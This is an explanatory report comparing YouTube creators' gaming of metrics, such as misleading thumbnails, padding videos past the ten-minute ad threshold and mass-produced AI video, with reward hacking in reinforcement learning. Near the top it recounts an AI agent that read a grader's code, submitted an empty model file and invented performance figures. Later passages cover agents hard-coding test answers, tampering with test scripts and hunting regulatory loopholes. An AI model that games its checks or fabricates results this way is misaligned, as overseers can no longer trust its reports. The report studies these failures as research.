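# What content creators' responses to platform algorithms show about reward hacking in AI

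## Platform rewards, reinforcement learning and how the two can be compared

Creators, the people who publish videos, posts and articles on online platforms, depend on ranking systems, the software that decides which items to show to whom. These systems respond to things they can count, such as clicks and minutes watched, so creators learn to raise the counts. Some do this by making better work, but others find ways that leave the audience no better off, or worse off. AI researchers call a closely related behaviour reward hacking, in which an AI system trained to get a high score gets it without doing the intended task. There is a long record of creators' behaviour, but how much it can tell us about reward hacking in AI is an open question.

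In 2021, Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommendation system, gave the example of a tennis fan searching in 2011 for highlights of that year's Wimbledon. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage of the match, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about it. The next two recommendations are also videos of fans talking. The fan clicks on all three videos without finding the highlights.

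*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an example involving an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. The agent, running on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to prepare data, select features, split the data, train a predictive model and evaluate it. An automatic checker would then look for a model file and a report containing three performance figures. The agent read the checker's code and worked out that the checker never opened the model file. It submitted an empty model file and a report with made-up figures, which passed every automated check.

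### What a creator sees

YouTube creators use a dashboard called Insights, until recently called Analytics. It shows impressions, click-through rate, views, watch time, average view duration, audience retention and, for channels in YouTube's payment programme, estimated revenue. YouTube counts an impression when at least half of a thumbnail is on screen for more than a second, and the click-through rate is how often an impression led to a view. Creators see these figures within hours of publishing, but they see their final earnings only between the 7th and the 12th of the following month.

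Much less is public about how these numbers determine reach. YouTube tells creators that it looks at appeal (whether people chose to watch), engagement (whether they stayed) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it), but it doesn't give the weights. It also says that some features of the site rely on certain signals more than others, but not by how much. There may be no single list of weights. According to Goodrow, a signal's importance varies from viewer to viewer. For example, if someone shares every video they watch, including the ones they rate one star, the system discounts their shares.

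YouTube also uses classifiers, programs that sort videos into categories. Human evaluators rate videos for such things as misinformation, and a model is trained to predict their ratings. YouTube then applies the model to the whole site and demotes videos labeled "borderline". The signals, their weights and the classifiers all change over time. A creator whose impressions drop by half cannot tell from the dashboard whether a classifier flagged the video, YouTube changed the weight of a signal, or viewers lost interest.

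YouTube says its recommendation system aims for long-term viewer satisfaction, which nobody can measure directly. The company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Most people never fill in the survey, so the satisfaction signal is based partly on another model's predictions of how they would have answered.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

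Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring the actions it tries and making high-scoring actions more likely.

The model gets a task, say a programming problem, and usually makes several attempts at it, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A grader then scores each attempt. For mathematics and code, the grader can be a fixed program, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes as a symbolic verifier or a suite of unit tests (short programs that run the code and check its results). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the graders developers use when no program can judge the answer. One common kind is a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and another is an AI judge.

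Next, the training program compares each attempt with its siblings. In the version that *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out, attempt $k$ with score $r_k$ gets an "advantage" of

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over all the attempts at that task (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Suppose the model makes eight attempts, two pass the tests and score 1, and six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the word choices in the two passing attempts become more likely and those in the six failures less likely. Then it moves to the next task and does the same again, many times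 over.

This procedure can reinforce reward hacking because, as *RISE* (2026) points out, every word in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether it helped or not. If an attempt contains nine sensible steps and one trick that fools the tests, the update strengthens all ten. When all eight attempts score the same, the formula gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training can therefore strengthen a trick only if the model happens to use it in at least one attempt and another attempt at the same task scores differently.

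A creator reads the dashboard and decides what to do next, but a model never needs to see its score, because the training program changes it from outside. An agent can also read and reason during an attempt, though, as the one with the empty model file did when it opened the checker. Thaman was testing finished models, so that run didn't change the model, and whatever led it to take the shortcut was already present when the run began.

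### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Watch time and unit tests are both proxies, measurable quantities used in place of what the designer wants. Wang and colleagues write $r^*$ for the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ for the training score, and locate the problem wherever the two would rank a pair of outputs differently.

Definitions of reward hacking vary in strictness. Thaman defines it as getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as an agent appearing successful to the evaluator while violating the objective. Wang and colleagues take a stricter definition from earlier work by Skalse and others, in which increasing the proxy must lower expected performance on the true objective. The looser definition suits a comparison with platforms better, because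 outsiders can rarely measure whether viewers ended up worse off. The same behaviour in people is usually called gaming.

The general principle goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on recommender systems and EU law, quotes this alongside the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later and better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

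*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for this, starting with Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government paid a cent for every rat's tail. People handed in thousands of tails, but live rats were seen without tails, and some residents began breeding rats. John and colleagues argue that pressure to raise a proxy without serving its goal arises when the proxy has consequences for the people or things it measures and there are ways to raise it that bypass the goal. Those ways often take less work, as cutting off a tail does compared with ridding a city of rats. They call this a pressure rather than a certainty because other forces can hold it back. For instance, a proxy that is causally tied to the goal is hard to raise on its own.

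John and colleagues cite machine learning as proof that proxies fail even when nobody intends to game them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws the same lesson from the AI literature, arguing that the gap between score and quality widens with optimization pressure and comes from the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. The mildest form of this failure, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant named "regressional", requires only chance. Suppose a video's measured success is its quality plus chance, and the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Then, on average, half of any top video's lead over the typical video is due to chance, and anyone who copies the top video is copying that part too.

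AI papers use social media as an example of reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists recommendation systems that promote emotionally extreme content alongside language models that hard-code the answers to unit tests. In that example, the ranking system does the hacking, and its reward is engagement. When creators are compared with AI agents instead, the ranking system is the grader, because it gives out the score that creators try to raise.

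### Responding, gaming and falsifying

Raising a score doesn't always mean abusing it. YouTube advises creators to replace a title like "In-depth analysis of economics in the coffee market" with one that begins "Why Is Your Coffee So Expensive?" The new title should win more clicks, and writing it is how YouTube wants creators to respond to that incentive.

The bedroom Wimbledon video is an example of gaming. Real people clicked on it and the count is accurate, but the count no longer reflects interest in what the video contains. In May 2026, YouTube's *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* forbade titles and thumbnails that lead viewers to expect something the video does not include.

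A creator who uses a bot to inflate views falsifies the measurement. YouTube defines views as legitimate views, so the dashboard count becomes false by YouTube's own definition. YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* bans using automatic systems to do this.

A coding agent can do all of these things. It can fix the program, write code that recognises the visible test cases and returns the expected answers (special-casing), or edit the test script so that it reports a pass (tampering). Thaman puts special-casing and tampering in separate categories. Better tests help against special-casing, while tampering is addressed by controlling who can write to which files.

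These categories are less distinct than the examples suggest. John and colleagues put "gamed" in scare quotes because one could equally describe the people concerned as responding rationally to their incentives. Platforms also make distinctions that look arbitrary from outside. The July 2026 version of YouTube's *Spam Policy* lets creators ask viewers for likes but not offer rewards for them, though neither practice improves the video. Whether the agent that invented figures gamed its score or falsified it depends on which score is meant. It gamed the checker's pass, since the checker correctly recorded that the report contained numbers, but it falsified the performance figure in the report.

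### Four questions for judging transfer

In this report, a human pattern transfers if the evidence about people gives good reason to expect the same pattern in AI agents trained by RL. A resemblance between people and AI agents is not enough to show this. It helps to ask whether the AI agent has the same incentive, information and means, and whether it learns in a way that would produce the same behaviour.

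In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) observe that social rules resemble reward functions, since both set measurable outcomes and thresholds but leave much of the intent unstated. They built 72 simulated rule systems and trained a language model inside them. For 32 of these, they took a real regulation and removed the amendments that had closed its loopholes, to see whether the model would rediscover them. Whenever the model found a loophole, the researchers patched it with a new rule and continued training.

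The incentive in such an experiment is one number, whereas a creator has rent to pay, a reputation, competitors and perhaps a dislike of making rubbish. John and colleagues treat such competing aims as constraints on how hard anyone pursues the proxy. If a human pattern depends on fear of losing an income, it matters whether anything in the agent's training has the same effect.

Liu and colleagues' model read the rules, the scoring rubric and every patch so far, but not the simulator's list of possible actions or how each action changed the outcome. YouTube shows creators less than this, and never shows them a rubric. Some other AI agents also see less than Liu and colleagues' model did, while others see the grader's source code. Behaviour that people develop because the reward is hidden may have no purpose for an agent that can see the reward.

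Creators and AI agents each have ways to influence their rewards that the other may lack. A creator can change a thumbnail or buy views but cannot edit YouTube's ranking code. A coding agent sometimes works in the same file system as its tests, where it may be able to change them. An agent in a sandbox without network access, however, cannot buy views.

Liu and colleagues offer a useful comparison for judging the role of learning. They trained one version of their model with RL and showed another the same growing list of patches without updating its parameters. On the 32 real regulations, the RL version recovered 61% of the historical loopholes and the other recovered 43%, so updating the parameters seems to matter. But sampling the untrained model in one large batch, with no feedback, recovered 54%. On rule systems rewritten into fictional worlds, this method recovered 61%, compared with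 52% for RL. Much of what looks like learned exploitation was therefore something the model could already do without RL. AI models also ran the simulations and matched loopholes to patches, so small differences deserve little weight.

Platforms also complicate the question of learning because, as John and colleagues note, a proxy can work by selection as easily as by incentive. If creators of misleading videos prosper and careful ones give up, a platform can fill with misleading videos even if no individual has learned anything.

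### What the human evidence can show

Research on creators comes mainly in four kinds, and they answer different questions.

In an audit, researchers give a system inputs they control, such as two videos that differ only in title, and record the outputs. This is the best way to find out how a ranking system or classifier responds, but it doesn't show whether creators know about the response or act on it. The results can also go out of date when the system is next updated.

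Interviews have roughly the opposite strengths. They record what creators believe, what they say they do and why, but they are weak evidence about the software. In FES's *Folk Theory*, Yin Liang, a researcher at Newcastle University, argues that creators work backwards from visible metrics to form "folk theories", informal and often inaccurate accounts of how the ranking works. The platform's own statements are an imperfect check on these theories. PPC Land's *YouTube finds no link between upload breaks and view counts*, a trade-press article, reports a YouTube FAQ that contradicts several common beliefs. The FAQ states, for example, that the recommendation system has no information about which videos earn money, which outsiders cannot easily verify. Even a false theory, though, shows what people do when they cannot see the reward.

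In a natural experiment, researchers study a change they did not make. For example, when a platform alters a payment rule on a known date, they can compare the creators it affected with those it did not. Of the four methods, this gives the strongest evidence that an incentive changed behaviour on a real platform. It does not reveal creators' motives, and it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is hard to verify when a platform changes several things at once.

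Content analysis counts features of published work, such as question marks in headlines or shocked faces in thumbnails, often across many thousands of items. It shows how common a practice is, but it can't distinguish a calculated trick from a habit or a fashion. Without performance data, it also can't show whether the practice worked.

Survivorship bias affects all of the evidence on creators, because the creators whom researchers can find, interview and track are mostly those who succeeded. If a thousand channels adopt a trick that does nothing and twenty of them grow anyway, a researcher who interviews large channels will meet some of the twenty and hear that the trick works. Channels that a platform has deleted for buying views also drop out of the sample, so falsification may look rarer than it was. Experiments on AI agents have an advantage here. Thaman's set-up logged every command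 and every file the agents read or wrote, in failed runs as well as successful ones.

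## Misleading thumbnails and titles on YouTube, and the move from clicks to watch time

The bedroom Wimbledon video could do well in 2011 because YouTube's search and recommendations team, which Cristos Goodrow took over early that year, put views above everything else. Its engineers had trained the recommendation software to maximize clicks. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Goodrow recalled that searches for footage of a recent fight could also lead to disappointing videos. Each click on one added a view, so the team's numbers improved even when viewers didn't find what they were looking for.

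### From views to watch time

On 15 March 2012, YouTube started choosing its suggested videos by watch time. It explained in a post that August that ranking by views had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, whether or not people went on to watch, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as a familiar example. The new system favoured videos that increased the time a viewer spent on the site, counting both the next video and the ones after it. The company reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. Business Insider pointed out that YouTube also had a commercial reason, because longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements.

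When YouTube moved from clicks to watch time, daily views immediately fell by about 20%, while the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. This is good evidence that the software had been sending people to videos they didn't want, but it isn't evidence about creators, who could not have changed their videos in a day. The rise in watch time also doesn't prove that viewers were better off, since YouTube was now trying to raise watch time.

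Some creators noticed the change immediately, and Goodrow remembered phone calls from people who thought the site was broken. One caller had quit a job to make videos, could no longer pay the mortgage and expected to have to go back to work. Goodrow, not the caller, described the videos as misleading. This is a single anecdote from the engineer responsible for the change, but it suggests that part of the improvement came from selection, the process John and colleagues describe, because some creators of misleading videos quit instead of learning to make better ones.

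Others stayed and adapted. By August, YouTube had heard from creators who were deliberately making shorter videos and from creators who were deliberately making longer ones. Both had a reason. If someone watches two and a half minutes of a five-minute video, retention is 50%. If the same person watches three minutes of a ten-minute video, retention is only 30%, but the watch time is higher. Creators who thought YouTube rewarded the percentage cut their videos, and creators who thought it rewarded the minutes padded them. (A later link between a video's length and its advertising income gave them a firmer reason to pad, which the next section covers.)

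YouTube told both groups that they were mistaken, because a short video doesn't get more reach just for being short and a long one can lose its audience. The algorithm rewarded a video's contribution to the whole viewing session, but creators had little way of seeing that. The reward had also changed before the dashboard did. For the first seven months after the change, creators who wanted watch-time figures had to rely largely on a downloadable report. YouTube added a proper "Time Watched" report on 11 October 2012 and announced the next day that search results would move to watch time as well.

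YouTube's move from clicks to watch time removed much of the benefit of attracting clicks from viewers who soon left. Within six months, though, creators had shifted some of their effort from thumbnails to video length and were guessing what the algorithm now rewarded from whichever metrics they could see.

### Asking viewers whether they were satisfied

Watch time is a flawed measure because it fully counts hours that viewers may not consider well spent. In his 2021 account for YouTube, Goodrow described staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To address this weakness, YouTube added its star-rating surveys, which also ask people why they gave a very high or very low rating.

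YouTube tests the model that predicts missing survey answers by keeping some real answers out of its training data and comparing them with its predictions. This shows how well the model predicts the answers of people who fill in surveys, but not whether people who ignore surveys feel the same way, or whether satisfied viewers have been well served. Goodrow himself raised the second problem, noting that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube corrects the satisfaction score in such cases by letting its classifiers override it.

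Goodrow also reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that's right, sensational videos had not even helped to increase watch time, the proxy. But the figure comes without details of how YouTube measured it. Outsiders are also less convinced that the company's priorities have changed. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being and cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers on how the algorithm works.

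It is harder to say how creators responded to the surveys, because the ratings are not among the main figures on their dashboard. In 2021, nine years after the move to watch time, a user was still asking Goodrow whether watching half of a five-minute video beats watching three minutes of a ten-minute one. The trade publication Tubefilter (2021) reported the answer that satisfaction matters most after "responsibility", so it depends on which video the viewer is more likely to find satisfying. Creators can't look that up. People who cannot see the reward may game it less, or they may keep trying to raise the visible numbers they think go with it.

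### Letting watch time choose the thumbnail

Thumbnails and titles were still the easiest part of a video to change, and creators wanted to know which ones worked. Third-party tools often show one version for a while, then another, and pick the one with the higher click-through rate. In June 2024, YouTube began widely rolling out its own test for thumbnails (YouTube, 2024), and it has since extended the feature to titles.

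YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* describes how a creator can upload and test up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of the two. YouTube divides the audience into groups of roughly equal size and shows the variants at the same time, and each account always sees the same one. The test ends when one variant has a statistically clear lead in share of watch time, or after two weeks at most. YouTube then shows everybody the winner, or the first variant uploaded if there is no clear winner. The creator can override the result.

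Showing the variants at the same time matters because a video's audience changes as the video ages. Early viewers are usually more likely than later ones to know the channel already, so a tool that shows one thumbnail on Monday and another on Thursday is partly comparing two different groups.

Comparing several versions of the same video resembles the way reinforcement learning compares several attempts at one task. Only the versions' relative scores matter, and the creator learns nothing from a tie. However, the creator still thinks up the versions and can ignore the result.

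YouTube chose watch time because it reflects both whether people click on a video and how long they watch it. A creator who pursues only clicks may end up making clickbait that drives viewers away.

An example with invented viewing figures shows when this works. *ThumbnailTruth* (Naveed, Uzmi and Qazi, 2025) describes a video in which a freelancer explains how they earned $500 in a week. Its thumbnail shows a stack of $100 bills and a claim to have made $10,000 in a day. Suppose the creator tests this thumbnail against an honest one, and YouTube shows each to 10,000 people. The honest one gets 500 clicks from people interested in freelancing, who watch for six minutes on average. The misleading one puts off 300 of those people but attracts 600 others, who leave after 40 seconds when they realise the claim is false. In the table's last row, the misleading thumbnail attracts the same 600 people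 but puts off none of those interested in freelancing.

| Thumbnail | Clicks | Click-through rate | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 500 | 5% | 500 × 6 = 3,000 minutes |
| Misleading, puts off 300 interested viewers | 800 | 8% | (200 × 6) + (600 × ⅔) = 1,600 minutes |
| Misleading, puts off nobody | 1,100 | 11% | (500 × 6) + (600 × ⅔) = 3,400 minutes |

If the false claim puts off the 300 freelancers, the honest thumbnail wins with about 65% of the watch time. A test based on click-through rate would have chosen the misleading thumbnail, which got 60% more clicks.

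If the freelancers click anyway, the misleading thumbnail wins, provided the test is large enough for the difference to be statistically clear. The thumbnail disappoints the same 600 people whether or not the freelancers click. With these numbers, it comes out ahead as long as it puts off fewer than 67 of the 500 interested viewers. A disappointed viewer adds a little watch time and cannot subtract any, so the test penalises the thumbnail only for losing interested viewers.

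The average viewing time falls from six minutes to about three, and YouTube warns that poor retention can hurt a video's performance. Predicted satisfaction also affects recommendations outside the test. The 600 disappointed people may therefore reduce the video's reach later, but nobody outside YouTube can say by how much.

Other misleading thumbnails should also survive the test. A thumbnail that promises a dramatic moment can keep viewers waiting for ten minutes, all of which counts as watch time. If all three variants mislead, the test picks the most effective one because there is no honest version to compare. YouTube leaves that problem to its separate rules against deceptive titles and thumbnails.

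### Copying what works

YouTube (2025) reported that creators had run more than 15 million thumbnail tests since the feature's launch in 2023. YouTube announced the feature that year, but most creators had to wait for the 2024 rollout. The figure doesn't show how many creators ran tests or how many tests produced a winner.

A small channel may learn little from testing thumbnails. YouTube warns that tests are often inconclusive when a video gets too few impressions or the thumbnails look too similar. It is easier to copy someone who has already done the tests, and MrBeast, who has more than 400 million subscribers, is the obvious choice. According to Gutelle's *YouTube is expanding a feature that lets creators “test and compare” titles*, other creators often imitate his thumbnail style, and many quickly change theirs when his research leads him to change his. MrBeast also built thumbnail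 testing into ViewStats, his analytics platform, so that ordinary creators could use his methods themselves.

Copying successful thumbnails is ordinary professional learning, and a clear, striking thumbnail need not mislead anyone. But copying can spread a design across YouTube even when most of the creators using it have no evidence that it works for them. A thumbnail that succeeds for MrBeast has worked on viewers who already know him, and some of its apparent advantage may be luck, which other creators can't copy.

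A design can also become less effective when other creators copy it. In its advice on the tests, YouTube told creators that orange can stand out "until everyone does orange", and then purple might. A thumbnail works partly by looking different from those around it, so the best design depends on what other creators are doing. By contrast, a trick that exploits a fixed set of unit tests keeps working however many agents use it, until somebody changes the tests.

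### What the thumbnail datasets can show

To measure misleading thumbnails directly, Naveed and colleagues collected videos for *ThumbnailTruth* from Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Pakistan, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used virtual private networks to appear to be in each country and searched in a private browser window to limit personalization. They searched for popular terms from Google Trends and, after finding that single characters such as "f" or a full stop turned up a surprising number of misleading videos, added those too. They also collected videos recommended beside the ones they had found.

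The researchers aimed for 200 misleading and 200 non-misleading videos per country, or 3,200 in all. Two people labelled each video after looking at both the thumbnail and the content. They called a thumbnail misleading if it exaggerated, made a false promise or didn't match the video's theme, but they allowed minor exaggeration if the theme was right. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers dropped videos on which the two disagreed and those that were unavailable or failed in processing. That left 2,843 videos, 1,359 of them misleading.

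The researchers set out to collect equal numbers of misleading and non-misleading thumbnails, so the 48% share in their dataset doesn't show how common misleading thumbnails are on YouTube. The dataset does show that they can reach very large audiences. The 1,359 videos with misleading thumbnails had more than 7.6 billion views in total, and each of the top ten had over 100 million. These figures don't show whether the thumbnails caused the views. The paper cites an earlier estimate that misleading thumbnails raise click-through rates by 14%, but public view counts can't confirm it because they don't show how many people saw a thumbnail and didn't click.

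A successor, Naveed, Pervez and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Clicks from Baits*, uses the same 2,843 videos, so it adds no new evidence about how common the practice is. It does give a useful list of tactics, largely carried over from the first paper:

- exaggerated before-and-after pictures, for instance of weight loss;
- celebrities in invented trouble, such as in jail or in hospital, often with made-up speech bubbles;
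- mansions, cars and private planes that have little to do with the video;
- fabricated images and unsupported claims, such as an animal with human features or the words "divorce confirmed";
- words like "exclusive", or swearing, without any context that justifies them;
- disturbing pictures on videos that people find by searching for a full stop, a local trend in some regions.

The celebrities in thumbnails were mostly athletes in Pakistan and Spain, but more often YouTubers and film actors in the United States. The same basic methods appeared in every country studied, which suggests that creators adapt a common set of tricks to local tastes. However, a content analysis like this can't show whether creators copied the tricks from each other or discovered them independently.

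Both papers also tracked what happened to the videos. Only 65 videos in the dataset came down over seven weeks. The misleading ones were 442 days old on average, and the ten most viewed averaged 924 days. These ages probably overstate how long a typical misleading video lasts, because the researchers could only collect videos that were still online. Even so, a video could evidently break the rule on misleading thumbnails, get 100 million views and still be online years later.

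Both papers were written mainly to test whether language models can spot misleading thumbnails. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), reached 93.8% accuracy when it could compare the thumbnail with subtitles and a description of the video. Every model sometimes missed thumbnails that promised a full film when the video was a slideshow. The researchers estimated that checking every upload would cost about $25 million a month, roughly 0.5% of YouTube's revenue.

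Accuracy on a balanced sample overstates how well such a detector would work on YouTube, where honest videos probably outnumber misleading ones by a wide margin. At its best, the model wrongly flagged about 7% of honest thumbnails. Suppose it catches 94% of misleading ones, and that 5% of YouTube's 20 million daily uploads are misleading, which is a guess for illustration. It would then catch 940,000 misleading thumbnails a day and wrongly flag about 1.3 million honest ones. Newer models should do better, but even a low error rate would affect many creators who had done nothing wrong.

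*YTClickbait21K* (Islam, Jubaer and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,238 videos from 40 channels in 29 countries, chosen for their popularity and variety. Three people from a pool of fifteen labelled each video independently, and the majority label was used. By this method, 9,653 videos (45.45%) were clickbait. This share wasn't fixed in advance, but it depends on the choice of channels, and would be higher if a few broadcasters were replaced with entertainers. News and documentary channels such as BBC News, Reuters and DW Documentary published mostly factual titles, while MrBeast, BRIGHT SIDE and Mo Vlogs had more attention-grabbing ones.

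The labels are also less clear-cut than those in *ThumbnailTruth*. The average kappa, which measures agreement between labellers, was 0.65, even though they rated their confidence at 4.79 out of 5. One reason may be the broader definition, which includes titles that withhold information to arouse curiosity but don't promise anything false. Under the guidelines, labellers also had to consider whether the channel's history suggested deception. This makes the comparison between channels partly circular, because a channel with a reputation for clickbait could get the label more easily.

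Neither dataset can therefore show whether misleading thumbnails became rarer after YouTube's 2012 move to watch time, which is the most important question about that change. Researchers would need comparable samples from before and after it, and ideally YouTube's own click and watch-time records. The datasets do show that misleading thumbnails still reached very large audiences more than a decade later, after YouTube had introduced watch-time ranking, surveys and an explicit ban.

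### Rules against mass-produced video

A channel can gain watch time by making each video more tempting, or by publishing a great many cheap videos and collecting a little from each. Generative AI has made the second method much easier, and the resulting low-quality material has become known as "AI slop". Changing how individual videos are scored does little to stop it if each video gets its few minutes without misleading viewers. YouTube has responded mostly with rules about who gets paid.

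On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its policy on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and specified that this included mass-produced videos. It called the change "a minor update" and said that such material had never been eligible for payment. Many creators thought the change was more significant. Digiday's *YouTube’s AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering* reported that some saw it as a crackdown on AI video, although YouTube's creator liaison said it wasn't specifically aimed at AI. The examples included repeated slideshows with similar narration, which people can make without AI but now usually make with it.

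Enforcement became more visible in 2026. In January, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting AI slop a priority for the year (Bloomberg, *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026*, 2026). That month, YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Termination is much harsher than withholding advertising income because it removes the channel entirely.

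YouTube then rewrote its guidance on payment, effective 16 July 2026. "Inauthentic content" became "generic or repetitive content". YouTube's definition, quoted in Tubefilter (2026), covers videos that look as if they come from a template, or that feel repetitive after several in a row from one channel. Examples include characters who repeatedly go through the same situation with the same outcome, and AI videos made from generic templates without the creator's own insights. Another category covers "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) adds that the guidance targets emotional manipulation and AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics, but does not ban AI-generated video.

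A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that this was "not a new policy" and that the aim was to give creators more useful feedback, much as the company had said in 2025. If so, YouTube changed what creators know about the reward without changing the reward itself. That could still change behaviour considerably. A creator who learns that identical plots count against a channel can start making original videos, or vary the plots just enough that they no longer count as identical.

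The new wording also depends more on judgement than watch time does. Whether a video contains someone's "authentic insights" is closer to what YouTube cares about than minutes watched, but it is harder to measure, so YouTube can more easily get it wrong. The creators most at risk from these errors run "faceless" channels, where they never appear on camera. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported that creators of entirely human-made faceless videos were losing out because the ranking system now favoured hosts who show themselves. These creators were also worried about a survey that asks viewers to rate videos for AI slop on a five-point scale.

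The definition that Tubefilter quotes doesn't require creators to appear on camera. But a viewer filling in a survey may not be able to tell a human voice over stock footage from an AI voice. This makes the creators' complaints plausible, though the complaints alone don't show that the creators are right. Auditors could test them by uploading matched videos with and without a visible host. If the creators are right, some will presumably start appearing on camera, which would make their channels look more authentic to YouTube without making the videos any better.

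### Counting a view from the first frame

YouTube stopped ranking videos by number of views in 2012. Since 24 August 2026, it has counted a view as soon as the first frame plays, in every format. This includes videos that start playing by themselves when someone hovers over a thumbnail on the home page (YouTube, 2026). The older, stricter count is now called "engaged views" and requires a click or viewing past the first few seconds.

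YouTube said it made the change for consistency, since it had counted views of Shorts, its short vertical videos, from the first frame since March 2025. PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026) quotes the company as saying that creators wanted an end to "metric confusion" and a better way to show sponsors how much exposure their videos get. The article also points out a contradiction, because one of YouTube's help pages described engaged views as a separate measure only for Shorts. In that case, the average viewing time of longer videos would appear to fall as more brief plays were counted. Two days later, YouTube defined engaged views for all formats and said it had not changed how it calculates click-through rate, average view duration and retention.

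Mendez, in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*, reported that some creators feared the new count would encourage a flood of low-quality video. Digiday also expected slop and clickbait to gain many public views, but it listed slop among the losers from the change.

YouTube's statement supports a calmer reading, at least for the rewards YouTube itself gives. The company says that recommendations have not changed and that creators still need engaged views to earn. Someone who fills the site with videos that play for half a second will therefore have a higher view count but no more advertising income. From February 2027, newcomers to the payment programme will also need 8,000 qualified watch hours in a year instead of 4,000, or 20 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days instead of 10 million.

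But sponsors also pay creators, often by the thousand views, and the public counter is the number they can see. For a creator who lives on sponsorships, the public view count is therefore part of the reward, and it has just become easier to raise. When YouTube made the same change to Shorts, a creator quoted in Digiday's *YouTube Shorts view count update wins over brands* predicted that beginners would chase the higher number and only later realise that they had been collecting "fake views". Beginners can find that out from their own dashboards, but a sponsor has to ask the creator for those figures.

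## The ten-minute video and a model of clickbait: does hiding the rules reduce gaming?

YouTube creators also earn money from ads that YouTube places before and during their videos. Until July 2020, a creator could allow only one ad break in a video shorter than ten minutes, but any number in a video of ten minutes or more. Creators reportedly earned about three to five dollars per thousand views for each ad, so a popular channel had good reason to make its videos at least ten minutes long.

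Most creators didn't know about the rule. YouTube's old tool for placing ad breaks showed an extra input box only when a video was long enough, so someone who made seven-minute videos might never have seen it. In November 2015, YouTube launched a new tool that always showed the option. The rule stayed the same, which makes the launch a natural experiment in how people respond when they learn how a reward works. Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used it to study how advertising affects what creators make videos about. The figures below come from that draft; the final version, Kerkhof (2024) in the *Economic Journal*, has the same main conclusion.

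### What creators did once they knew

Anna Kerkhof, an economist at the ifo Institute in Munich, collected the upload histories of German channels from January 2013 to January 2017. Her main analysis covers 10,599 channels that carried advertising and whose median video was shorter than ten minutes before the new tool was introduced.

Before November 2015, the distribution of video lengths showed nothing unusual at ten minutes. Afterwards, videos bunched just above that length, most clearly on channels whose videos had already been fairly close to it. Channels without advertising showed no similar rise in videos of ten to fourteen minutes. This pattern is hard to explain without the ad rule. But the new tool also made ad breaks easier to place, so some of the response may be due to convenience.

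Kerkhof mainly asked whether the creators also changed their topics. Kerkhof counted a video as mainstream if it had at least one keyword from the top 1% by views for that month and category. About 45% of videos met this definition.

Kerkhof estimated the effect with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. One group was the 2,513 channels whose share of ten-to-fourteen-minute videos rose by at least five percentage points after November 2015. The other 8,086 channels were the comparison group. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shift in what Germans were watching, cancels out.

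However, creators decided for themselves whether to lengthen their videos. A creator who cares a lot about money might both make longer videos and chase popular subjects, so the comparison would mix the effect of extra ad breaks with the effect of wanting money. Kerkhof therefore used an instrument, a variable that makes some channels more likely to cross the threshold for reasons unrelated to such motives. The instrument was the channel's median video length before November 2015. A nine-minute video is easier to stretch to ten minutes than a three-minute one, and creators who hadn't heard of the threshold could not have chosen their earlier video lengths because of it.

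The estimate is one effect divided by another. Each extra minute of earlier length made a channel about 2.9 percentage points more likely to join the group with longer videos and made its later videos about 0.6 percentage points less likely to be mainstream. If earlier length affected the choice of subject only by helping channels cross the threshold, crossing it must have lowered the probability of a mainstream video by about 0.6 ÷ 2.9, or roughly 20 percentage points, nearly half of the 45% baseline. Without the instrument, the estimated effect was close to zero, which fits Kerkhof's suspicion that creators motivated by money were masking it.

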